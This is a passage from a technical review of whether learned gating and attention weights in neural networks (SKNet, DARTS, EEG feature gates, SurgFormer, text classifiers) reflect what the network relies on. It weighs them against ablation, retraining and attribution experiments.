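If gates behave similarly, most of the drops in the experiments above could also come from spoofing. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Niu and colleagues searched for the least harmful constant weights, so the share caused by spoofing is unknown.

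Combining one photograph's weights with another's features can produce a pairing that never occurred in training, even when the weights and features are each ordinary. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a geometric example. Suppose a network's normal states fill a disc of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc.

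Grant and colleagues found such shifts with all three common intervention methods they examined. Some shifts are harmless, such as those that the next layer's weights cancel exactly. Others activate pathways that normal inputs leave inactive. Whether that matters depends on the claim the experiment is meant to support.

A drop in accuracy therefore tends to exaggerate how important the gate is, but it can also understate it, because an unusual state can produce the right answer through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about how common this is. It also cites evidence that the distortions grow with the distance between the original state and its replacement, which is a reason to prefer small changes to a gate over large ones.

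The problem is smaller when a gate combines finished predictions. *KALEIDO* (2026) describes a forecasting system whose gate averages several arms, whose accuracy can be measured separately. Equal weights were worse than the learned gate in 23 of 24 test cases. On one dataset, equal weights raised the error by 71% to 97%, because a poor arm then counted as much as a good one. Yet the best single arm, chosen with hindsight, was only 4.2% worse than the gate overall. In this system, the learned weights keep bad forecasts out of the average.

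### Replacing weights with their average

Replacing a gate's weights with their average is usually the mildest change, because the later layers still receive something close to their normal input. *Backbone-Conditional Behavior of Modality Gating in Multi-Modal Prostate MRI Segmentation* (Shu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports this replacement in 30 trained networks that outline prostate cancer. The gates weight three kinds of MRI scan of the same patient: a T2-weighted scan, which mainly shows anatomy, and two diffusion scans, HBV and ADC. Half the networks use nnU-Net, a convolutional design, and half use Mamba, which processes its input as a sequence.

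| | nnU-Net | Mamba |
|---|---|---|
| Average weights (T2-weighted, HBV, ADC) | 0.52, 0.26, 0.22 | 0.47, 0.30, 0.23 |
| Standard deviation of the weights between patients | 0.0033 | 0.0365 |
| Loss in detection score with average weights | 0.001 | 0.036 |
| Loss in overlap with the marked cancers | 0.000 | 0.043 |

The two designs have almost the same average weights, but only Mamba depends on adjusting them to each patient. The overlap fell in all 15 Mamba networks. The averages, which most studies of kernel-size gates report, don't show this difference.

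The Mamba result also suggests that small shifts in a gate can matter. The gate's weights typically varied by less than 0.04 between patients, yet removing that variation measurably harmed performance. SKNet could likewise depend on the small shifts in its weights as objects get larger.

The replacement in the nnU-Net experiment kept the weights at 0.52, 0.26 and 0.22, so the result doesn't mean that they are irrelevant. It also doesn't show that the T2-weighted scan matters most. Both designs give that scan the largest weight, but Shu and colleagues describe the diffusion scans as carrying the dominant signal for this cancer. The networks process each scan separately before the gate, so the weights may partly compensate for features of different sizes.

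### Training with equal weights from the start

Training a separate network for each gate setting avoids giving later layers inputs unlike those they saw in training. However, comparing these networks measures what a learned gate adds, rather than what one trained network needs. If a network trained with equal gate weights is nearly as accurate, the learned distribution of weights explains little of the accuracy.

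Fatan Serj, Parraga and Otazu (2026), in *Unsupervised Local Plasticity in a Multi-Frequency VisNet Hierarchy*, compared several gates on a side branch of an image network. Their standard gate is a saliency map, which emphasises conspicuous positions and is computed from the image with a fixed formula rather than learned. They tested each version on CIFAR-10 with 14 random seeds.

| Side branch | Accuracy |
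|---|---|
| With the saliency gate | 80.1% |
| With a uniform gate | 79.4% |
| With a random gate | 78.6% |
| No side branch | 77.9% |

The side branch adds 2.2 points in total, and 1.5 of these remain when the gate is uniform, so only 0.7 come from the gate's pattern. The map therefore has some value, but reading it as an account of what the branch contributes would miss about two thirds of the gain. The random gate performs worse than the uniform one, so a bad pattern can be worse than no pattern.

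Learned gates sometimes improve a network's score only slightly. *Beyond Student* (2026) describes compressed image networks with a learned gate over several output heads. Versions without the gate scored 0.24 to 0.45 points lower on CIFAR-100.

*Dual-Kernel Adapter* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison for kernel sizes. An adapter is a small trainable module added to a large pretrained network whose own parameters stay fixed. This one runs a 51×51 and a 5×5 convolution side by side and simply adds the results. Zhu and colleagues also built a version with an SKNet-style gate and trained both versions to diagnose COVID-19 from chest X-rays.

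| Share of the training images | Learned gate | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.63% | 88.98% | 89.01% |
| 1.25% | 91.05% | 91.06% |
| 100% | 99.21% | 99.21% |

Zhu and colleagues suggest that the gate does slightly worse on small datasets because it needs more data to generalise. A difference of 0.03 points is too small to support that, and the two versions probably perform equally well. The kernels themselves seem to matter, since versions with only one of the two branches were less accurate.

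Zhu and colleagues don't report the gate's weights. Even a weight of 0.8 on the 51×51 branch would not explain the accuracy, because a network without the gate does just as well. The comparison covers only one dataset, and it doesn't show how the gated network would perform if someone equalised the gate's weights after training. Results from dynamic convolution suggest that accuracy could fall sharply.

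## Experiments that remove a branch and compare the damage with its weight

If gating weights show which branches a network relies on, removing a heavily weighted branch should do more damage than removing a lightly weighted one. Testing this requires ranking the branches by weight and by damage, then comparing the rankings. For kernel-size gates, the closest evidence comes from SKNet. Li and colleagues published some of its weights and also trained versions with other sets of kernels. Closer comparisons exist for other kinds of learned gate.

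### SKNet with other kernels

Li and colleagues trained SKNet-50 from scratch with different kernels in its blocks, and either gated the branches or added them. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet validation images that each version misclassified. The 5×5 and 7×7 kernels are 3×3 kernels with dilation 2 and 3.

| Kernels in each block | Error without a gate | Error with the gate |
|---|---|---|
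| 3×3 | 22.23% | – |
| 5×5 | 25.14% | – |
| 7×7 | 25.51% | – |
| 3×3 and 3×3 | – | 20.91% |
| 3×3 and 5×5 | 21.76% | 20.79% |
| 3×3 and 7×7 | 21.82% | 20.97% |
| 5×5 and 7×7 | 23.64% | 23.09% |
| 3×3, 5×5 and 7×7 | 21.47% | 20.76% |

The standard network gates a 3×3 and a 5×5 branch. Training it without the 5×5 branch raises the error by 1.44 points, and training it without the 3×3 branch raises it by 4.35 points, three times as much. The published weights are much closer to equal, with an average split of at most about 0.6 to 0.4, so someone reading them would have judged the two branches about equally important.

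The larger loss may come from gaps in the remaining kernels rather than from the importance of fine detail. The larger kernels are dilated, so a block without the 3×3 branch has no spatial kernel that covers neighbouring positions. Every version without that branch has an error above 23%. Testing a network with only dense 5×5 kernels would show whether the gaps or the size cause the loss. Li and colleagues tried a dense 5×5 kernel only as a second branch beside the 3×3, where it did as well as the dilated one, with an error of 20.80%.

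The 1.44 points are also hard to attribute to scale. Leaving out the 5×5 branch removes the larger kernel, but it also removes a set of parameters and the gate, which needs two branches to work. Replacing the 5×5 kernel with a second 3×3 kernel removes only the larger size, and this lowers accuracy by 0.12 points. More than 90% of the improvement over the plain 3×3 network therefore doesn't need a second scale. The remaining 0.12 points correspond to about 60 of the 50,000 validation images, and Li and colleagues don't report the variation between runs, which would show whether such a difference is reliable.

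Extra parameters explain little of the improvement. Making the plain network wider or deeper, until it was about as large as SKNet, lowered its error by only 0.10 to 0.23 points. The gate probably explains much more. SENet-50, an earlier network with only 3×3 kernels and a gate that scales whole channels according to the image, has an error of 21.12%, which is 1.11 points lower than the plain network's. Most of SKNet's advantage could therefore come from adjusting its channels to each image, regardless of kernel size.

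The damage from leaving out a branch also depends on which other branches are present, so there is no single figure to compare with its weight. The three-branch version with the gate loses 0.03 points without the 7×7 branch, 0.21 without the 5×5 and 2.33 without the 3×3. But leaving out the 5×5 loses 1.44 points when the 3×3 is the only other branch. Part of that difference comes from losing the gate, and part presumably comes from the 7×7 branch compensating for the missing 5×5.

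*ABSE-NET* (2026), a network that cleans up speech for hearing aids, provides another comparison with kernels of equal size. A layer with one kernel of width 5 scored 7.92 decibels on a measure of how closely the output matches clean speech, while three kernels of width 1 scored 8.13 and three of width 3 scored 8.98. Mixed widths gave the best results overall, so different sizes did help. The branches merge into a single convolution after training, so three kernels of width 1 become one kernel of width 1, which a kernel of width 5 can reproduce exactly. Since the three kernels added nothing to what the layer can compute but still did better than the wider one, they must have made training easier.

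*PFGNet* uses a gate to mix kernels of size 9, 15 and 31. Each size alone did worse than a combination, and fixed weights did worse than the learned gate. Given the results from SKNet and *ABSE-NET*, this is weak evidence that the network needs several scales, because a combination also has more branches than a single size.

*InceptionNeXt* (2023) has no gate. A horizontal kernel 11 positions long, a vertical one of the same length and a 3×3 kernel each process an eighth of the channels, and the other channels pass through unchanged. Removing either long kernel lowered ImageNet accuracy from 82.3% to 81.9%, and removing the 3×3 kernel lowered it to 82.0%. Equal shares of the channels went with nearly equal losses, but the experiment can't show whether learned weights over the kernels would have predicted those losses, because the design has none.

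### Architecture search

Researchers who design networks automatically have tested the link between weight and importance more directly, because their method depends on it. On each connection of a large search network, *DARTS* keeps the operation with the largest softmax weight. If the weights don't measure how useful the operations are, *DARTS* can discard the wrong ones. Papers still commonly assume that they do. *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026), an overview of the field, describes the weights as the importance of each operation, and so does *MIDAS* (2026), whose weights depend on the input, as SKNet's do.

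*Rethinking Architecture Selection in Differentiable NAS* tested in 2021 whether operations with larger weights give higher accuracy. On each connection, the researchers kept one operation at a time, trained the rest of the search network until it converged again and measured its accuracy. In one search network, each connection offered only a 3×3 convolution or a skip connection. The skip connection had the larger weight on 12 of the 14 connections, but the convolution gave higher accuracy on half of them. On at least five connections, therefore, the operation with the larger weight gave lower accuracy.

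Another search network included a 3×3 convolution and an operation that ignored its input and produced random noise. On some connections, the noise operation had the larger weight.

#### Why the skip connection gains weight

The 2021 paper explains the preference for skip connections with an argument about variance, which starts from the observation that successive layers in some networks approximate the same feature map. In an ordinary stack of layers such as VGG, each layer does a different job, and swapping two of them cut accuracy from 92.7% to 9.8%. The accuracy of ResNet, which has skip connections, fell only from 93.9% to 83.2%. The search network's accuracy fell from 88.4% to 81.1% when the researchers swapped two connections in each of its repeating units.

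Call the ideal feature map m. The skip connection offers its input x as an approximation of m, and the convolution offers its output o(x). The search network mixes them with weights that sum to one:

mixture = w_skip·x + w_conv·o(x)

Let S be the variance of the skip connection's error, x − m, and C the variance of the convolution's error, o(x) − m. If the two errors are uncorrelated, the variance of the mixture's error is w_skip²·S + w_conv²·C. The weights that minimise it are

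w_skip = C / (S + C), w_conv = S / (S + C)

This is the usual rule for averaging two measurements of different precision. With S = 1 and C = 4, the skip connection gets a weight of 0.8 and the convolution 0.2. If the errors are correlated, the rule subtracts their covariance from both S and C, which makes the weights more uneven. A covariance of 0.9 raises the skip connection's weight to 0.97.

The input x is usually the better approximation of m because it already combines the work of earlier connections, while o(x) is the output of a single convolution. As the search network improves, x gets closer to m and the skip connection gains still more weight. The researchers also observed this pattern, with the gap between the two weights growing as validation accuracy rose. The derivation assumes that x, o(x) and m have the same scale, so this difficulty is separate from the rescaling problem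 and would remain if every branch had a normalised output.

In this small calculation, the weights predict the immediate damage. Removing the skip connection and giving the convolution all the weight raises the error variance from 0.8 to 4, while removing the convolution instead raises it only to 1. The prediction fails once the network can adapt, because a convolution left alone can learn to approximate m better, while a skip connection has no parameters to train. Also, x is accurate only because of convolutions elsewhere in the network, and a design that keeps the skip connection on 12 of 14 connections has lost most of those convolutions.

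Two convolutions of different sizes are more evenly matched than a convolution and a skip connection, since both are trainable and take the same input. A kernel-size gate is therefore likely to be less biased. But the averaging rule still applies wherever two branches approximate the same thing, and it gives more weight to the branch with the steadier output.

Zhou, El-Khamy and Song (2025), in *Regularizing Differentiable Architecture Search with Smooth Activation*, extend the argument to a third operation, average pooling, and reach the same conclusion about skip connections. They also show that a small initial imbalance can be enough to cause the problem. When they started the skip connection at a weight of 0.216 and the other four operations at 0.196 each, the original method and one of its successors never recovered. With an extra penalty on the average of the softmax inputs, the weights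 did recover, and the 3×3 convolution, the right choice, ended with the largest weight.

Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the penalty pushing the softmax inputs far below zero. That can't fully explain it, because subtracting the same amount from every input leaves a softmax unchanged. More likely, the penalty dominates the gradient. The optimiser they describe divides each step by the typical size of the gradient, so a large constant term would slow changes in the differences between operations and keep one that gains an early lead from dominating the others. Either way, the experiment suggests that training the weights differently can make them more informative.

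#### Choosing by removal

The 2021 paper proposes removing operations instead. In the trained search network, the researchers switched off one operation at a time, left the others running and measured the accuracy without retraining. They judged that this test didn't need retraining because switching off one operation disturbs the network less than keeping only one. They kept the operation whose removal lowered accuracy the most, then trained the network for five more epochs to recover from the loss of the discarded operations before moving to the next connection.

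They trained the resulting designs from scratch on CIFAR-10, and ran two controls.

| How the operations were chosen | Weights during the search | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Largest weight, as in *DARTS* | Learned | 3.00% |
| Largest weight, with extra training between choices | Learned | 2.85% |
| Most damage when removed, with extra training between choices | Learned | 2.61% |
| Most damage when removed, with extra training between choices | Fixed and equal | 2.87% |

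Choosing operations by removal cut the error by 0.39 percentage points. The extra training accounts for 0.15 points and the choice of operations for the other 0.24. The gains were larger where the weights had failed badly. The error fell from 4.85% to 2.79% when the choice was between a skip connection and a convolution, and from 7.20% to 2.64% when it was between noise and a convolution.

When the weights were kept equal during the search, removal found designs about as good as those found with learned weights, or better, in most of the search spaces tested, but not in the one in the table. Learning the weights can evidently help train the search network even when ranking branches by weight is a poor guide to which ones to keep.

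All these error rates come from new networks, so they measure how good a design is and are only indirect evidence of what the search network relied on. The comparison on 14 connections is more direct, but it covers only skip connections and a single kernel size. The full set of candidates includes 3×3 and 5×5 convolutions, and on three connections picked at random, the order of the weights didn't match the order of the accuracies. Three connections are too few to show how often the weights would rank two kernel sizes wrongly.

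*Learning Novel Transformer Architecture for Time-series Forecasting* (Zhang, Zhu and Gao, 2025) applied the same idea to networks that predict electricity demand, weather and similar series. The candidate operations included one-dimensional convolutions of width 1, 3 and 5. Zhang and colleagues kept the weights equal, switched off one operation at a time and kept the one whose removal increased the error most. The resulting forecasting error was 1.2% lower than with *DARTS* on one dataset of electrical transformer temperatures and 4.9% lower on another. They say a pilot experiment showed the weights to be unreliable, but the evidence they cite is this same comparison of final errors, and they ran the search only once per dataset.

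*DASH* (2026) freezes the operations' own parameters while it learns the weights over them, on the grounds that training both together mixes up the choice of an operation with the operation's adaptation to the search. Frozen parameters can't grow to compensate for a small weight. But the branches also can't adapt during the search, so each weight reflects how useful its branch is with its existing parameters.

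#### Weights that predicted the better kernel size

The best evidence in favour of the weights comes from reinforcement learning, in which a network learns to act by trial and error from rewards. *Differentiable Architecture Search for Reinforcement Learning* (Miao, Song and colleagues, 2021) applied *DARTS* to networks that play simple video games. On one game, Dodgeball, the weights of most operations fell during the search, especially those of the 5×5 convolutions, and an ordinary 3×3 convolution ended with the highest weight. Miao and colleagues then trained one standard game-playing network with only 3×3 kernels and another with only 5×5 kernels.

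| Average reward on Dodgeball | 3×3 kernels | 5×5 kernels |
|---|---|---|
| Training on unlimited levels | 15.1 ± 2.5 | 13.2 ± 2.3 |
| Training on 200 levels | 12.1 ± 1.7 | 9.8 ± 2.1 |
| New levels, after training on 200 | 10.2 ± 2.3 | 5.9 ± 1.7 |

The smaller kernels did better in all three rows, as the weights had suggested. This comparison is more relevant here than the 2021 results on skip connections because it pairs the weights of two kernel sizes with the performance of networks built from each.

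The test is small, however. Each result comes from three runs, and the difference on unlimited levels is within the spread between them. The 3×3 network's advantage is largest on new levels after limited training, which could mean that the 5×5 network, with nearly three times as many weights per kernel, memorised the 200 levels. The 3×3 kernels would then be better because they are harder to overfit, regardless of the size of the structures on the screen. The result also doesn't show what removing the 5×5 operations from the search network would have done, because both networks are separate from it.

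On another game, Plunder, the search chose a design with several 5×5 kernels. Training the same pair of networks on Plunder would have been a stronger test. If the 5×5 network had performed better there, the weights would have favoured the better kernel size both when it was small and when it was large, and a general bias towards small kernels could not explain the agreement.

Other results from Miao and colleagues suggest that the weights carried useful information. As the weights changed during the search on one game, the designs derived from them generally improved, though progress was less steady on some other games. Early designs consisted mainly of skip connections and linear operations, and later ones had more convolutions followed by ReLUs. In the 2021 image experiments, skip connections gained weight during training, so the bias towards them isn't universal. One search network earned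 a reward of 0.9 instead of 3.1 when the weights were frozen at equal values.

### Seven features of simulated brain signals

*Gate-Based Feature Importance in Simulation-Based Inference for EEG* (Deshmukh, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest comparison of gate values with the effects of removal. Deshmukh and colleagues simulated EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity from the scalp, using a model of interacting groups of neurons. They then trained a network to recover four of the model's parameters, such as how strongly the groups connect, from seven summary features for each of five electrodes.

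A small gate took the seven features of each recording, computed a weight for each, and multiplied each feature by its weight. One version used a softmax and the other a sigmoid. To score a feature's importance from the gate's weights, Deshmukh and colleagues multiplied the feature's absolute value by its weight and averaged the result over many recordings. To measure its importance by removal, they trained a new network without that feature and recorded the fall in R², which is 1 when the network recovers the parameters perfectly. They did all of this with nine random seeds.

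| Feature | Fall in R² without it | Rank by removal | Rank by sigmoid gate | Rank by softmax gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total signal power | 0.210 | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| Kurtosis | 0.042 | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Skewness | 0.041 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Hjorth complexity | 0.041 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Hjorth mobility | 0.031 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Dominant frequency | 0.012 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Spectral slope | 0.002 | 7 | 5 | 3 |

Removing total signal power did five times as much damage as removing any other feature, yet the gates gave it the lowest or second-lowest weight. Rank correlation is 1 when two orders agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other. The rank correlation between gate weight and removal damage averaged −0.61 for the sigmoid gate and −0.56 for the softmax gate. For both gates it was negative in all nine seeds, which gives a p-value of 0.0039, the lowest possible with nine seeds. The two gates' rankings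 agreed fairly well with each other, with a correlation of 0.64, so a researcher who checked only whether the ranking was stable would have been reassured.

Poor training doesn't explain the disagreement, since R² was 0.791 without a gate, 0.792 with the sigmoid gate and 0.761 with the softmax gate. No single feature explains it either. The correlation was still −0.41 for both gates without total signal power, and −0.30 for the sigmoid and −0.33 for the softmax without dominant frequency as well.

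For the weights alone, without the features' absolute values, the correlations were weaker, at −0.30 and −0.21, but still significantly below zero. Part of the disagreement therefore comes from including the absolute values in the score. Deshmukh and colleagues had standardised the features, but features with the same standard deviation can differ in average absolute value. A feature that is usually near zero and occasionally extreme has a lower average than one with a bell-shaped distribution, so it gets a lower score at the same weight. The contribution ratio also multiplies weight by size. In this case, including size made the gate a worse guide to the effect of removal.

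The seven features also differ in how easily others can replace them. Doubling the strength of a signal quadruples its total power but leaves the other six features unchanged, because they describe only the signal's shape and rhythm. Removing total power therefore deprives the network of its only direct measure of strength. A network without dominant frequency can still get much the same information from spectral slope and from Hjorth mobility, which measures how fast the signal varies. Retraining without dominant frequency could do little damage even if the original network used that feature heavily. This may explain why the gates and the removals give different results for the features that describe rhythm, but it doesn't explain the low rank of total power, which the network needed and could not replace.

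The network could still have used total power despite its low weight. The gated features enter the next layer as separate inputs, so that layer can scale a feature back up after the gate has shrunk it. The layer after a kernel-size gate can't do this, because it receives only the sum of the branches. This is a reason to expect weight and damage to disagree less extremely for kernel sizes than for these features.

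Deshmukh and colleagues used simulated data and gated numerical features, not convolution kernels or images. They also retrained once for each feature and seed, not separately for each kind of gate, so for at least one of the two kinds, the removal results come from a different kind of network. They don't claim to know what the gate weights reflected. They conclude that researchers should check learned weights against the effects of removal before reporting them as importance, which applies to kernel-size gates even if the figure of −0.61 does not.

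### Local and global branches in SurgFormer

*SurgFormer* (Shahbazi, Akbari and colleagues, 2026) reports both the weights a gate gives to each branch and the effect of removing each branch. The network predicts how an organ, represented as a mesh of several thousand points, deforms when a surgical tool pushes or pulls it. A local branch combines information from neighbouring points, a global branch combines information from the whole mesh, and a feedforward branch processes each point by itself. A softmax gate weights the three branches separately for every point and channel. The local and global branches are comparable to small and large kernels, although they use attention instead of convolution.

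| Version | Typical error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| All branches, learned gate | 0.018 | 0.022 |
| Without the local branch | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Without the global branch | 0.022 | 0.029 |
| Without the feedforward branch | 0.020 | 0.025 |
| All branches, equal weights | 0.021 | 0.027 |

The local branch matters most by this measure and the feedforward branch least. Making the weights equal does slightly more harm than removing the feedforward branch, which suggests that the learned weights are useful. Some of these differences may be noise. On a separate score out of 100, the full network averaged 97.21, with a standard deviation of 1.06 between runs. It scored 96.41 without the feedforward branch and 96.02 with equal weights. The paper reports two different scores for the version without the global branch, 95.68 in one place and 94.36 in another.

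Shahbazi and colleagues plot how the gate divides its weight at each depth, but they give no numbers and don't compare the division with the damage from removing a branch. That comparison would be hard to make because the division changes with depth, while each removal takes a branch out of the whole network. The global branch exists only at the coarser levels, so removing it also affects fewer layers than removing the local branch. Removing one branch at one level at a time would give a damage figure for every weight in the plot.

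### What retraining measures

The SKNet and EEG experiments compare networks trained separately, with and without some part. They therefore test reliance under retraining, where a new network may learn to compensate for the missing part.

This compensation can be almost complete. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) reports an experiment that sorted the units of several image networks into ten bands by weight size, removed one band and trained the remaining network for up to 20 epochs. On CIFAR-10, two ResNets recovered from the removal of any band except the one with the largest weights, sometimes reaching a higher accuracy than before. Without that band, they stayed at about 10% accuracy, no better than guessing.

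This partly supports reading large weights as important, since the network could not replace the units that had them. Below the top band, however, a weight's size didn't predict whether the network could recover. These are also ordinary weights inside layers rather than weights over branches. In SKNet, the average splits are close to even, so no branch stands out as the top band does.

Retraining a network without a branch can also exaggerate that branch's importance. In *ABSE-NET*, extra branches improved the result even though a single wide kernel could compute everything the merged layer could. If a branch helps mainly at the start of training, a network that never had it may end up worse, even if a trained network could lose it without much harm. A small weight on such a branch would accurately describe the trained network, but the retrained comparison would wrongly suggest that the weight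 was misleading.

Removing a branch from the trained network avoids both problems. *G-Wave* (2026), a system that learns to send and receive radio signals, has four branches at different time scales and no learned gate. Switching off the three coarser branches in the trained receiver, one at a time, raised the share of wrongly received bits by 6%, 32% and 23%. Switching off the finest raised that share to about 0.45, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The trained receiver clearly depends on its finest branch, but a result so close to guessing can't show how much useful information the branch carried. Some of the damage may come from giving later layers unfamiliar inputs, as may also happen when an experimenter alters a gate. The result also doesn't show whether the coarser branches could take over after retraining.

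An average over all images can also hide what a branch does. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that removing parts of two trained networks, without retraining, generally lowered overall accuracy but consistently improved accuracy on particular classes. A 5×5 branch might help a network recognise buildings and hinder it with birds. Removing the branch would then barely change overall accuracy, and someone comparing that change with the branch's weight would conclude that the network hardly used it.

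Whether to disable the branch in a trained network or train a new network without it depends on what the weights are supposed to show. Suppose a network has 76% accuracy and a weight of 0.7 on its 5×5 branch. Replacing the branch's output with its average lowers accuracy to 55%, while a new network trained without the branch reaches 75.5%. In this invented example, the first network relies on its 5×5 branch, but large kernels aren't needed to recognise the photographs.

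Removing a branch from the trained network is the fairer test of a gating weight. It also takes much less computation, since it needs only another pass through the validation images. Li and colleagues trained each large version of SKNet for 100 epochs on eight graphics processors. They could have tested the branches of the finished network in a small fraction of that time, and the result would have been easier to compare with the weights they published.

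Some researchers compromise by training briefly after each removal, as in the search experiments of 2021. A few epochs let the later layers adjust to the missing branch, which reduces the damage from unfamiliar inputs. But the other branches also learn to compensate for the missing one, so as the extra training gets longer, the result increasingly reflects how much the task requires that branch rather than how much the original network relied on it.

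## Comparisons with attribution methods and with filtered images

Besides removing branches, researchers can compare gating weights with attributions, which are scores that another method assigns to parts of a network for their contribution to an output. Researchers who study language models made such comparisons with attention weights in 2019, and the dispute that followed is the closest precedent for kernel-size gates. Attributions can show how much each branch contributes, but an experimenter has to filter the image to learn what size of structures the network relies on.

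### The dispute over attention weights

The models in the dispute read a text and classify it, for example as a positive or negative film review. An encoder turns each of the T words into a vector h. An attention layer then computes a softmax weight α for each word and adds the weighted vectors:

sum = α₁·h₁ + α₂·h₂ + … + α_T·h_T

An SKNet block computes a weighted sum of two branches, much as a text classifier with attention computes a weighted sum over words. People often took the words with the largest weights to be the reason for the classification.

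Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights show which words a model relies on. If they do, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different outputs. To test agreement, they compared the weights with the gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in a word, and with the change in output when they left the word out. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of words and −1 when they disagree on every pair.

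On film reviews from IMDb, τ averaged 0.37 between the weights and the gradients and about 0.30 between the weights and the effect of leaving words out. Across the datasets, the gradients and the leave-out effects generally agreed better with each other than with the weights. These results used a recurrent encoder, which mixes information from the whole text into each word's vector. With a simpler encoder that processes each word separately, the agreement between the weights and the gradients rose to about 0.65.

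For the second test, Jain and Wallace shuffled the weights among the words and searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals without changing the output by more than 0.01. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted the word "waste", but other weights that highlighted "was" gave the same output. The main exception was a set of hospital notes, where changing the weights changed the output for patients with diabetes, probably because a few words clearly indicated the diagnosis.

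Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set weights to zero in trained text classifiers and rescaled the others to sum to one. In models that weight whole sentences, removing the sentence with the largest weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one. But in 84% to 90% of test texts, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the classification.

Serrano and Smith then removed items one after another until the classification changed, and compared several orders of removal. A good ranking should need few removals. In every model with an encoder, the number of texts on which ranking by the gradient with respect to the weights needed fewer removals was at least 1.6 times the number on which ranking by the weights did. In models without an encoder, the weights did about as well as the gradients. They conclude that attention weights are a noisy predictor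 of importance.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted Jain and Wallace's weak correlations but objected to their search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text and ignored the part of the model that computes them, so they hadn't shown that any trained model would produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first false.

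In "Attention is not not Explanation", Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed stricter tests of whether attention weights explain a model's output. The first test trains the model with equal weights. This barely lowered the score on two sets of news texts, and they dropped those sets because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". The second trains the model from eight random seeds to measure how much the weights vary by chance. The third trains an adversary, a complete model that imitates the original's outputs while keeping its weights as different as possible. On IMDb, the adversary classified reviews as accurately as the original did, with clearly different weights.

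Finally, they gave the weights from each model to a simple network that processes each word separately. The table shows this network's F1 score, which combines the share of positive cases it found with the share of its positive answers that were right.

| Weights in the simple network | Diabetes notes | Anaemia notes | SST film reviews | IMDb film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
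| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped a network that had no part in producing them, so they carry information about which words matter for the task. The adversary's weights performed much worse on three of the four datasets. This is good evidence that the learned weights aren't arbitrary, but weaker evidence that they are faithful, because a word can be useful for the task even if the original model didn't rely on it. Wiegreffe and Pinter say that the adversaries should give pause to anyone looking for a single faithful interpretation.

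### What carries over to two or three branches

The argument from alternative weights loses much of its force for a single gate. An IMDb review has 179 words on average, so 178 weights can vary freely while the output is a single number. A gate over two branches has only one free weight per channel:

V = U₅ + a·(U₃ − U₅)

Changing the weight a changes the combined output V wherever the branches differ. If very different values of a give the same answer, either the branches are nearly identical or the later layers remove the difference. Across a whole network, though, many different sets of weights can still give the same answer, because SKNet-50 computes 7,552 such values for each image.

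Rank correlations need more care when there are so few branches to rank. Two branches have only two possible orders, so the rankings by weight and by attribution match half the time by chance. With three branches, they match completely one time in six. An experimenter would have to pool many images and blocks to tell whether the agreement exceeded chance.

The test with equal weights also applies to weights over kernel sizes. The chest X-ray adapter with 51×51 and 5×5 kernels would fail it, since a plain sum of its branches did as well as the learned gate. The problem with recurrent encoders applies too, because a 5×5 branch receives maps in which earlier layers have already mixed several scales, just as a word's vector can contain information about other words.

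In later studies, the results depended on the task. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) found that equal weights did about as well as learned ones in text classification, and warned that conclusions from that task might not hold for others. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reported that an adversary like Wiegreffe and Pinter's failed to produce different weights when trained on question answering and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. A survey, *Attention, please! A survey of Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning* (2021), describes a study which concluded that attention weights are interpretable only where the model needs them and where they don't reduce to a gating unit. A kernel-size gate is a gating unit, so this conclusion counts against interpreting its weights.

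Language researchers also encountered the scaling problem. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposes measuring the length of the weighted vector, ‖α·f(x)‖, where f(x) is the vector that the weight multiplies. This length is the numerator of the contribution ratio. Vector length matters because, according to the summary in *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (2025), frequent words often get large weights but have short vectors. Judging by weight alone therefore overestimates how much they add.

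### Where the dispute stands

Researchers still debate whether attention weights can be used directly as explanations, according to *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025). Much recent work tests the weights against interventions instead of displaying them, a shift that *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) also describes. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) recounts ablation studies in which some heads, the parallel attention units of a layer, attended strongly to neighbouring words but were among the least important.

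The most encouraging result comes from Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*. They wanted to predict how much a model's answer depends on each part of a text. Averaging the attention weights over all heads worked for some models and badly for others, such as Phi-3.5-mini. So they gave each head a coefficient θ and scored each part of the text as

score = sum over heads of θ × (attention from that head)

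The coefficients were fitted by removing random parts of 2,000 texts, 32 times each, and measuring the effect on the answers. On new texts, the scores did about as well as methods that need dozens of removals for every text. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies a similar idea to regions of an image, using 1,152 attention values per region in a model with 32 layers of 36 heads each.

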